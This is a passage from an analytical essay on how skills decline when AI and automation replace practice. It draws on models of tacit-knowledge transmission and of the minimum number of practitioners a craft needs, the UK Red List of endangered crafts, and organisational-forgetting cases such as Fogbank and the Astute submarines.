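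The last objection is to the remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, which is to suppress AI advice until the stock has recovered and then cap the AI's accuracy permanently. In the example, suppose very accurate AI arrives when the stock is 3.17. After 17 cohorts the stock is down to 1.09, and a cap at the merely accurate level would no longer save it, because the critical level under that cap is 1.23. Suppressing the advice for four cohorts first would raise the stock to 1.28, and the cap would then work. After 19 cohorts the stock is below 0.96, and even a permanent ban would not save it.

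Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit. They prefer to strengthen the institutions that collect and check human knowledge, such as universities and open repositories. This is more feasible, and a country can do it alone, but the protection that pooling provides grows slowly and may not keep up with AI that improves quickly.

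### Who learns from whom

Some knowledge never enters a shared stock, because experts can't fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how this tacit knowledge passes from one generation to the next. In the model, everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's skill.

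In Ide's numerical example, each expert's project consists of 2.7 units of routine work. Machines do one unit and novices do the rest, so each working expert trains 1.7 novices on average. There are as many novices as experts, so the best 59% of experts can train the entire next generation. The skills of the other 41% die out. Because novices copy only the better experts, average skill rises, and output grows by 30% per generation.

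Now machines take over another half unit of the novices' work. Each expert trains only 1.2 novices, so it takes the best 83% of experts to train all the novices. No novice is out of work, but some now learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills. Growth slows to 10% per generation.

Output nevertheless rises at first. Machines do the newly automated work twice as well as novices, which raises each team's output by 41%. Weaker experts can also start producing with the novices whom the top experts no longer need, which adds another 19%. Together, these gains raise output by 68%.

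| Generations after the change | Output without further automation | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

Output never falls from one generation to the next, so the problem isn't visible from the right-hand column alone. Reversing the automation at any time would restore the old growth rate, so there is also no tipping point. But the reversal wouldn't recover the lost growth, because the best skills would have spread less widely in the meantime.

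Employers have too little reason to prevent this. Working under a top expert may be worth more to a novice than the machine's work is worth to the expert, but novices can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. The most they can offer is to work for free, and automation makes their labor less valuable to the expert.

The result changes if experts need fewer than one novice each. If they need 0.8, every generation has at most 80% as many skilled experts as the one before, and at most a third are left after five generations. Novices without a mentor learn nothing in this version, so output tends to zero. Even then, the decline is proportional rather than runaway, and the number of experts grows again if those who remain begin training more than one novice each.

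Automation can also help people learn. If machines save experts enough supervision time, each expert can run more projects and train more novices in total. New kinds of work for novices have a similar effect, and automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early data on entry-level hiring fit displacement of novices better than these helpful effects, but the data don't show whom the displaced novices end up learning from. The best evidence that this matters is a study from outside AI, by Oyer, which Ide cites. It found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

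## Craft lineages and the minimum number of practitioners

In Ide's model, a novice ends up with exactly the mentor's skill, but real apprentices often fall short. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which nearly every learner ends up worse than the master, and a skill survives only because a learner occasionally surpasses the master. Small groups produce fewer such learners, so each skill decays if the group falls below some minimum size. Anthropologists have argued over the model ever since, partly because the evidence from experiments, island toolkits and living crafts is mixed.

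### Copying the best of N people

Henrich wanted to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools for many thousands of years. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago.

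In the model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount a, and b measures how much the copies vary. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The best of N people is ahead of the average by b × ln N, so the lead grows with the size of the group, though slowly. Learners who copy that person lose a − 0.577b on average. Skill grows when the lead is larger than the loss, which means when

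N > exp(a/b − 0.577)

| Difficulty of the skill (a/b) | People needed to keep it up |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the minimum number of practitioners by about 2.7. A skill is difficult in this sense if it is hard to copy and everyone tends to make the same mistakes. Varied attempts lower the difficulty, because some turn out to be improvements.

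Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people in the relevant pool, after leaving out children, one sex and perhaps the old. If isolation cut the pool from 4,000 to 1,000, skills with a difficulty between about 7.5 and 8.9 would go from improving slowly to declining, while easier ones would keep improving, but more slowly. That fits the archaeological record, in which bone tools disappeared but stone tools became somewhat finer. People would end up with simpler techniques that a group of their size could maintain, such as throwing clubs and one-piece spears.

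### A threshold without hysteresis

In this model, group size (N) is fixed from outside, so a group below the threshold stays the same size while its skill declines by the same amount every generation, which is linear depletion. A fishery with depensation differs because a population below its critical number keeps shrinking.

The model has no hysteresis, because restoring N also restores growth, however much skill the group has lost. For a skill with a difficulty of 5, average skill drops by about 2b in total if the number of people falls from 100 to 50 for four generations. If the number then returns to 100, skill starts to grow again at once, but it takes about eleven generations to recover because 100 is only just above the threshold of 83. With 200 people, it would take between two and three generations. A society that restores its numbers to just above the threshold may therefore need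 centuries to regain its old level of skill.

Henrich notes that population size, N, depends partly on skill. If worse work drives away customers and a craft then takes on fewer apprentices, N falls along with skill. This feedback, which his equation doesn't include, could create a point beyond which the craft keeps shrinking.

The equation also predicts that small crafts lose skill easily. A single master who trains a single apprentice has N = 1, so the line loses skill every generation unless copying is very easy. Twenty makers can maintain a skill only if its difficulty is below about 3.6. Whether real crafts behave like this depends on how large a and b are, and few people have measured them. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues) cites one attempt, in which Bell estimated both numbers from women in Tonga learning a new weaving technique. His results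 made a loss of skill quite plausible if the teachers weren't good enough.

### Groups in the laboratory

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea with 366 male students, as Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes. The students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first saw how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. Over 15 rounds they could choose another player from a ranking by score and study that player's work.

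By the last round, some groups made only arrowheads. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of ending up with only the simple task, making arrowheads. The right-hand column below shows how many groups would lose the net if each player independently had that chance.

| Group size | Groups | Groups left with only arrowheads | Expected if players were independent |
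|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The match is close, although the 80% comes from the same data. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and argued that larger groups did worse. Derex replied that individual players in larger groups were, if anything, more likely to make nets, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. He added that large groups are supposed to have an advantage simply because they contain more people who might keep the skill.

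Under that defence, the experiment supports the claim that small groups lose hard skills more often, but it is much weaker evidence for a threshold in societal competence. If each person independently has a 20% chance of keeping a skill, the chance that at least one person keeps it is 36% in a group of two, 59% in a group of four, 83% in a group of eight and 97% in a group of sixteen. Larger groups are safer, but there is no critical group size.

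Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) used chains of learners instead. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, each newcomer in one version could learn from only one person in the previous generation, while in the other, five newcomers could learn from five predecessors. The chains with five predecessors did markedly better at hard tasks such as tying complex knots and editing images.

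Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite in an experiment where 543 students made paper planes. Flight distance increased by 1.21 metres over eight generations in chains where each student saw one earlier plane, but did not clearly improve where students saw two or four. Students in the larger groups had better planes to copy, but copied them less exactly.

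Fay and colleagues suspect that students who had to look at every plane, good and bad, couldn't remember them all. In the two earlier experiments, people could see the scores and study only the best work, and most participants in Muthukrishna's second experiment chose to look at a single example. The explanation is plausible, but Fay and colleagues have not tested it against the alternatives. If it is right, a large number of practitioners helps a learner only if the learner can find the good ones. In an office where everyone hands in AI-assisted work, a trainee can't easily tell which of 100 colleagues would be best without AI, so the effective N may be far below 100.

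### Fishing tackle and the dispute over populations

The best-known support from outside the laboratory comes from the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd, who in 2010 compared fishing tackle across ten Pacific island groups at the time of Western contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a bamboo crab trap scored 16, according to the science writer Ridley. Larger populations, up to Hawaii's 275,000 people, had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

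*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of food shortages did not explain the link.

The link between population size and tool complexity is disputed for hunter-gatherers. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, analysed data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and rejected it. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution (2020)* argues that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on risk instead. For example, people build more elaborate harpoons where missing a seal can mean starving. It also argues that Henrich's model works as claimed only if skill levels are implausibly high.

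Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two of them, including Kline and Boyd's, supported the population size explanation, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the six reused the same or very similar data, and that all of this work relied on census counts. The theory depends on how many people share knowledge, and a band of 50 hunters who regularly meet their neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failed prediction can always be attributed to unmeasured contact. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still describes the findings as conflicting, and suggests that the link may hold better for food producers than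 for hunter-gatherers.

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute what happened in Tasmania. They accept that the Tasmanians stopped making bone points, but no other type of artefact. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. Henrich had compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, a colder place where people used bows, barbed spears and seal nets. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. So climate alone probably doesn't explain the sparse Tasmanian toolkit, but the evidence for an actual loss is largely the disappearance of one simple tool and a disputed change in diet.

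For present-day crafts, the more important disagreements concern how people learn.

Vaesen and colleagues doubt that learners copy the best person. In many small societies people learn mainly from their parents, and in Vaesen's simulations population size makes no difference if everyone learns only from a parent. Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually start with their parents and later turn to experts, as Aka boys in Central Africa do when they learn hunting from great elephant hunters. In Henrich's equation, combining the two kinds of learning does not change the threshold, but the equation assumes that learners lose no skill, on average, when they learn from a parent. If they lost as much as in any other copying, and half of them relied on parents, the threshold would be squared, rising from 83 people to about 6,900 for a skill with a difficulty of 5. The idea of a minimum still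 holds, but this objection makes the figures in the table even less certain.

The objection about practice is more serious. An apprentice who copies a skill imperfectly can spend the next twenty years improving, and a group that loses its most gifted members can train for longer. Specialisation also increases practice: when a society leaves pottery to a few potters, fewer people learn it, but each potter practises far more and the pots may improve. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies have more specialists, so Kline and Boyd's result might reflect specialisation rather than a larger pool of people to copy. Specialisation also means that we can't infer a minimum number of craftspeople from an island's population, since only some of Hawaii's 275,000 people made nets.

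The two sides also disagree about what a partial loss does. Vaesen and colleagues say that a group whose skill with fishing nets falls by a tenth may simply catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. Henrich and colleagues reply that people who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, rather than bows that are 10% worse, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless too. Both can be right, because skills differ. A craft with one indispensable step can fail suddenly even though its practitioners have been losing skill gradually.

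### The Red List of living crafts

The British charity Heritage Crafts, formerly the Heritage Crafts Association, publishes a Red List that ranks crafts by how likely they are to survive. The first report, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts*, defined a heritage craft as one that uses manual skill and traditional materials, designs and techniques, and that people have practised for at least two successive generations. Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* lists the four categories: extirpated, critically endangered, endangered and currently viable. "Extirpated" means extinct in the UK, so practitioners may remain abroad. According to the archaeology society EXARC, "critically endangered" means there is a serious risk that nobody will practise the craft in the next generation.

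The charity does not use a fixed minimum number of makers. It considers the number of makers and trainees, the makers' ages, and whether people have opportunities to learn. Practical Boat Owner's *The Red List* reports that, for the 2025 edition, the charity contacted over 900 organisations and individuals and combined the facts about makers and training with more subjective judgements about each craft's prospects.

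| Edition | Crafts covered | Critically endangered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 169 | 17 | 10% |
| 2019 | 212 | 36 | 17% |
| 2023 | 259 | 62 | 24% |
| 2025 | 285 | 72 | 25% |

Much of this increase comes from adding crafts to the list, so it is weak evidence of a rapid collapse. *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (IHBC, 2025), a notice from the Institute of Historic Building Conservation, reports that nine of the critically endangered crafts are new entries and three moved there from other categories. Since the total rose by only ten, two others must have left the category. The net change in two years among crafts the charity was already following was therefore one craft. *Wanted* (Morris, 2025) mentions Welsh thatching and ship figurehead carving among the additions to the wider list. A new entry can still be bad news, but the craft may have been in trouble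 for decades before anyone added it.

No craft became extinct in the UK between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the Red List of Endangered Crafts. If all 62 crafts that were critically endangered in 2023 were to disappear at an even pace over a 25-year generation, about five would have gone by 2025. Two years is a short time, and some crafts may have survived because the list brought them help, but crafts with very few makers seem able to survive for quite a while.

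BBC's *Heritage Crafts* lists high energy prices, cheaper production overseas and dwindling interest as threats to these crafts. Sussex Heritage Trust's *Newly Published Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2026) adds inflation, the pandemic, Brexit and how training is funded. Most of these pressures come from outside and would hurt a craft with 500 makers as well as one with five. Dwindling interest, though, could partly result from decline, since few people apply to learn a trade they have never seen anyone do.

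### Until the last maker

HCA (2019) listed paper mould and deckle making as extinct after Ron MacDonald, the last practitioner in the UK, died in 2017. The mould is a wire-covered frame that a papermaker dips into a vat of pulp, and the deckle is the rim that gives the sheet its edges.

Makers who no longer attract apprentices usually go on working until they retire or die, so a craft can be unable to recover without help for thirty years and still have people practicing it. The critical number could therefore have been much higher than one, even though the craft went on until nobody was left.

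Chance adds to the difficulty. Suppose each maker trains one successor on average, but the number varies by luck, following a Poisson distribution in which 37% of makers train nobody. The craft then has no tendency to shrink and no depensation.

| Makers now | Chance that the craft is gone after one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% |
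| 20 | almost zero | 0.2% |

Small crafts would die out far more often than large ones. The risk rises smoothly as makers become fewer, though an observer could wrongly infer a critical number between five and ten. Demand also matters. If each maker trained only 0.8 successors on average, a craft with 20 makers would have a 6% chance of dying out within five generations, instead of 0.2%.

A better test would be whether small crafts attract fewer trainees per maker than large ones with similar demand, which would be evidence of depensation. Heritage Crafts already counts trainees and makers, but demand is harder to measure, and a declining market reduces both counts together. For now, the record fits a steady decline driven by outside pressure, with chance events ending the smallest crafts, at least as well as it fits a critical number of practitioners well above one.

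### Crafts that came back

Some crafts have returned after the last maker stopped, unlike a fish stock in a closed fishery, which cannot recover once the last fish is gone. HCA listed sieve and riddle making (a riddle is a coarse sieve) as extinct in 2017 and as revived in 2019. After European contact, Tongan weavers lost a sophisticated technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Henrich and colleagues report that people later began reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

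A community that regains a lost craft may practice it less well than before. Henrich describes the Banks Islands in the Pacific, whose people lost the ability to build canoes and went without them for a time. By the middle of the nineteenth century, people on the largest island were gradually regaining the skill, but their canoes were still cruder than the old ones and couldn't travel beyond the local group of islands.

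These crafts also had an advantage that many professions lack, in that a sieve or a piece of weaving shows how it was made. A learner can take it apart and check a new one against it. A radiologist's report records the conclusion but very little of how the radiologist looked at the image. Reviving that kind of skill would depend more on living teachers, or on recordings of experts at work made while there still are some. The same problem arises when organisations try to recover a lost industrial process.

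A revival can also be fragile. In Henrich's model, people may reinvent a skill many times and lose it again each time, because too few others are there to learn and improve it. Revivals are also at risk in the table of successors, which involves no threshold. A craft revived by one enthusiast still has a 37% chance of disappearing within a generation, even if such enthusiasts train one successor on average. If that enthusiast trains four people who each carry on the work, the chance that the craft disappears in the generation after them drops to about 2%.

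## Institutional memory: organisations that forgot how

An organisation can keep its records and still lose the ability to make something it once made. Its institutional memory is the knowledge held in its people, routines and records. Levitt and March (1988) describe a collective memory that "often endures but is sometimes lost". Economists have tried to measure how fast this knowledge fades in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulance companies. In two defence programmes, governments noticed a loss only when they needed the work done again.

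### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons

Records hold explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on without meeting, but not tacit knowledge, which novices in Ide's model get only by working for an expert.

Owning a machine does not always mean knowing how to operate it. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut tells the story of Moses Brown, a New England textile maker who bought a spinning machine built by two Scotsmen. The Scotsmen had seen the English system that the machine imitated, but didn't know how to operate it. Brown had to wait for Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in England, to repair it.

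*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the idea of tacit knowledge to the bomb. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the difficulty to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he considered designing a bomb too simple a task, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. If much of what those engineers learned was tacit, it can be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped and the designers had nobody to teach, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

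Nuclear weapons could still be reinvented. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945 without any predecessor to learn from. A later team would start with the published physics, much better computers and the knowledge that a bomb can be built. Uninvention in this sense means delay and expense, and how much of each depends on the relearning rate.

Some strategists think that after nuclear disarmament, states could still deter one another by being able to rebuild their weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes Ford's warning that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how to make the loss of this capability last. His answer combines the erosion of tacit knowledge with dismantling the materials and institutions and creating new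 rules. If he is right, forgetting alone can't be relied on to keep a capability lost.

### How fast production experience fades

Economists usually measure an organisation's forgetting with one equation:

E(now) = λ × E(last month) + q

E is the stock of production experience, q is what the organisation produced this month, and λ is the share of experience that carries over from one month to the next. If λ is 0.96, a plant that stops producing loses 4% of its experience in the first month and 39% in a year.

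That is roughly what Lanier Benkard estimated in 2000 for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had put the loss far higher, at 15% to 25% a month, for the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. That figure comes from a book by César Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut, which gives Peter Thompson's later estimate for the same yards as 3% to 6%.

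| Estimate | Loss per month | Loss after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 | 15–25% | 86–97% |
| Liberty ships, reanalysis as Hidalgo gives it | 3–6% | 31–52% |
| L-1011 airliner, 2000 | about 4% | 39% |

Even the lower rates of forgetting may be too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building, and concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had also found that part of the yards' rise in productivity came at the expense of quality. If a yard later slowed down because it had gone back to welding properly, its lower productivity would not be evidence of forgetting.

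The airliner estimate has met a similar objection. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that simpler explanations fit the data at least as well. Two of them had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that they first looked at strikes, because production workers get out of practice while they are away. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. They then modelled costs using strikes, parts shortages and the number of grounded aircraft, which matters because airlines sometimes demand parts from unfinished planes. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, including a rise that came while output was increasing. They had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute,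 but forgetting again played a much smaller role.

The strikes are a mild test of forgetting, because supervisors and managers took over on the production line and stayed in practice while the workers were out, whereas nobody stays in practice when a line closes for ten years.

Forgetting may be even slower in professional work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm. Again, a firm with ongoing projects keeps practising, so this is weak evidence about a firm that hands its work over to AI.

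These studies suggest that knowledge survives short interruptions better than the first estimates implied, but none comes close to showing how long interruptions affect it.

### Departures and fading skill

All these estimates treat the organisation as a single unit. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could study individuals because their data on ambulance trips to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 identified the paramedics. They found that departures accounted for twice as much of the forgetting as the fading of experience among paramedics who stayed.

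Suppose that from one period to the next a company keeps 90% of the value of the experience of employees who stay, but only 70% for those who leave. Fading then removes 10% of the value of each person's experience, and a departure removes another 20%, the same two-to-one ratio that David and Brachet found.

Organisations lose skills when people leave and when those who stay fall out of practice, and the two losses need different remedies. Better pay keeps people from leaving, while refresher training and shorter idle periods keep them in practice. Poor records make both losses worse, because existing staff can't use them to refresh their memories and newcomers can't learn from them.

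The two-to-one ratio probably doesn't apply to a profession with 25-year careers. Ambulance companies struggle to keep paramedics, and David and Brachet's framework implies that skill fading matters less where people don't stay long. In a law firm whose partners stay for decades and let AI do the drafting, more skill could be lost through fading than through departures.

### Does forgetting tip?

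In the standard equation, experience depletes in proportion to its stock, so it has only one stable level for any given production rate. If 96% of experience carries over each month (λ = 0.96), a plant that builds three planes a month settles at 75 planes' worth. If orders drop to one a month, the stock falls to about 56 in a year, on its way to 25. Returning orders to three a month is enough to bring it back towards 75, but slowly, and it reaches only 63 after another year.

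A runaway decline needs something more, and customers could supply it. Suppose every doubling of experience cuts the cost of a plane by 20% and the price follows the cost. Losing 1% of the experience then raises the price by about 0.32%. If that price rise drives away more than 1% of orders, experience ends up falling by more than the original 1%, and the loss feeds itself. In the terms used for feedbacks earlier, the gain is

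g = 0.32 × (percentage of orders lost for each 1% rise in price)

The gain exceeds 1 if a 1% price rise loses more than about 3.1% of orders. Customers of a whole industry are rarely that sensitive to price, but customers of a single product with a close rival may be. The L-1011 had a close rival in the DC-10. A translator who works without AI now has a close rival too, so clients' sensitivity to price may matter more for tipping than how fast translators forget.

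### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. In the early 1990s, the US government decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish the W76, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. By then almost all the institutional knowledge of how to make Fogbank was gone.

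The new plant had problems in the 2007 financial year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, was worried enough to pay to develop a substitute material as well. The NNSA has produced usable Fogbank since spring 2008, eight years after the decision to restart production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported that the first refurbished warhead came a year late and that fixing the problem cost about $69 million.

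GAO said that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The NNSA denied this in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces, insisting that it had never lost the recipe, that any new plant for a complex material has start-up problems, and that retirements had only complicated the task.

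The cause of the failure suggests that both were partly right. The original process had depended on an impurity in the ingredients. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, newer cleaning methods removed the substance responsible for it. The original workers had made good material by following their recipe, without knowing that the impurity mattered. The agency could therefore have had the recipe and still failed to make Fogbank.

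Better records would not have been enough to preserve the Fogbank process, because even the retired workers didn't know that it depended on an impurity in the raw materials. In the usual examples of tacit knowledge, experts can do the task even if they can't explain it, but these workers' success also depended on the materials they were supplied. Had the plant stayed open, its staff would probably have noticed when cleaner ingredients began to produce bad batches, and could have compared them with recent good ones.

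The loss doesn't look like a tipping point. The government closed the plant on purpose, and the experts then retired one after another. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that each retirement made the next more likely. Only the result was abrupt, because a warhead material either meets its specification or doesn't, and one missing step was enough to spoil it.

The loss of Fogbank was also reversible. According to the NNSA, the new material is at least as good as the old, and its makers now understand why it works. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that people had used the loss to argue for designing new warheads, when all it took was some emphasis on restarting production. That somewhat understates the difficulty of a job that took eight years, but the country did solve the problem with ordinary money and chemistry, without needing a surviving expert.

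### The Astute submarines

Britain lost experience in designing and building submarines. The shipyard at Barrow had built the Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles, and had done most of the design work in the 1980s. By the time the Ministry of Defence ordered the first three Astute-class attack submarines in 1997, many of the experienced people had gone. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee, by 2009 the three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion (53%) over budget.

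The research organisation RAND reviewed the programme for the ministry in 2011 and partly blamed skills that had declined between the two classes. The other causes it found were that the ministry had cut its own technical staff and given more responsibility to a main contractor with little experience of designing submarines, and that the yard was learning new design software at the same time. Lost skills therefore explain only part of the £1.35 billion, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much.

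From 2003, Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy, sent experienced designers and managers to help with HMS Astute. The submarine joined the Royal Navy in 2010.

It is harder to judge whether Barrow had fallen below a critical number than it is for Fogbank. Submarine designers learn largely from other submarine designers, so a small team can struggle to do the work and teach it too. Barrow's need for outside help could mean that its team had become too small to do both. It could also mean that the team had shrunk steadily and could have rebuilt itself, but too slowly for a ministry that was already years behind. Because the Americans came to help, we can't tell whether the team would have recovered on its own.

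### Same discovery, different bill

An organisation may be unable to tell a steady loss of skilled staff from a loss that has passed a critical number. A design office with 40 designers and no orders, for example, might lose two designers a year without replacing them. Its managers would discover how few were left when an order arrived, and training each replacement would cost £300,000.

In one version of the office, recruits can learn from records, old designs and practice, so the bill grows by £600,000 for each year the firm waits. In the other, recruits need experienced colleagues to teach them. If fewer than ten designers remain, they can't both draw and teach, and the office keeps shrinking even with its old orders and hiring budget. The firm then also has to borrow ten experts from abroad for five years, at £250,000 each per year.

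| Year the order arrives | Designers left | Recruits can learn alone | Recruits need colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | £3.0m | £3.0m |
| 10 | 20 | £6.0m | £6.0m |
| 15 | 10 | £9.0m | £9.0m |
| 16 | 8 | £9.6m | £22.1m |
| 20 | 0 | £12.0m | £24.5m |

Both versions have the same headcount, the same surprise and the same bills for the first 15 years. In year 16 one version costs more than twice as much as the other, and if no foreign experts are available, money may not be enough. To find out which kind of office this is, a manager should check whether the last few recruits became competent without much help, because counting the designers won't show the difference.

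Fogbank resembles the first version, with a hard puzzle added to the bill. Astute could be either.

### How often someone asks for the work

Both losses stayed hidden because nobody needed the work for years. Where demand is constant, an organisation finds out much sooner. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It had misjudged its workload, but because customers ring every day, it discovered the mistake within weeks, while the people who could do the work were still there.

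The bank's mistake involved work that the AI was failing to do. If the bot had handled the work, there would have been no complaints, and the bank would have needed people to work without it only during an outage or a dispute. A better and more reliable AI would make such occasions rarer and the bank's position more like that of the American warhead programme in the 1990s.

Some organisations create the demand for a skill themselves. A Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine (2026) describes a research centre that preserves weapons knowledge, as well as new ways of teaching that knowledge to recruits. At Ise in Japan, builders replace the main shrine buildings every 20 years, partly to pass on the techniques, as kingcnut notes. That is longer than the gap between the closure of the Fogbank plant and the decision to reopen it, but at Ise everyone knows that the next rebuilding is coming, and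 a carpenter who learns at one can still be there to teach at the next.

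## Trained professions: what the evidence on AI shows so far

The carpenters at Ise can pass on their craft because each rebuilding brings teachers and learners together. A profession that has lost most of its practitioners also needs teachers, and often schools, examiners and enough cases to practise on. Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects professionals' unaided skill and the hiring of beginners, but they have hardly any data on how it affects a profession's ability to train successors.

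### How fast a profession can regrow

Suppose training takes five years and each practitioner can train one novice at a time. The yearly intake is then at most 20% of the profession. With 30-year careers, about 3.3% retire each year, so the profession can grow by at most 16.7% a year. A profession that has shrunk from 1,000 practitioners to 100 needs about 15 years to regrow at that rate, plus the five years before its first novices qualify. If all 100 take on a novice at once, the profession has about 185 members after five years, 340 after ten, 630 after fifteen and 1,160 after twenty.

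A shortage of teachers can delay this profession's recovery but can't prevent it, because there is no critical number of practitioners below which recovery fails. Ten practitioners would need nearly 40 years to get back to 1,000, but their growth rate per head would be the same as for 100 or 500. Each practitioner has time to train six successors in a 30-year career and needs to train only one to keep the number steady.

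The 20% figure is an upper limit. Practitioners who teach have less time for other work, and somebody has to pay the novices. If employers don't want novices, or nobody applies, the profession shrinks no matter how many people could teach.

### When training needs a minimum size

A profession has a critical size when its training depends on something that can't shrink with it. Suppose a school must enrol at least 12 students a year to stay open. If employers want every novice they can get, 60 practitioners are enough, because together they can take on 12 novices a year. If employers hire only to replace people who retire, 60 practitioners create two vacancies a year, and the profession needs 360 members to fill a class. At 350 members the class doesn't fill, the school closes, and the profession loses 3.3% of its members a year with nobody to replace them.

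The critical number is therefore 60 or 360 for the same school and the same teachers, depending on what employers want. A school can also get around its critical number more easily than a fishery can. It could run a class every second year, which would cut the 360 to 180, or a government could pay for the empty seats. These options are cheap while the school exists but cost more once it has closed and its teachers have gone elsewhere.

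An examining board has a minimum size too, since it needs senior people who can examine candidates they haven't taught. Trainees also need enough cases. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites research estimating that a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients for adequate detection. If a clinic switched its AI off for only 100 colonoscopies a year, one trainee would need more than five years to do 539 unaided, even if that trainee did all of them. If trainees can learn unaided work only by doing it unaided, AI could leave a profession with too few unaided cases for training before it has lost any practitioners.

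### Unaided skill: experienced doctors

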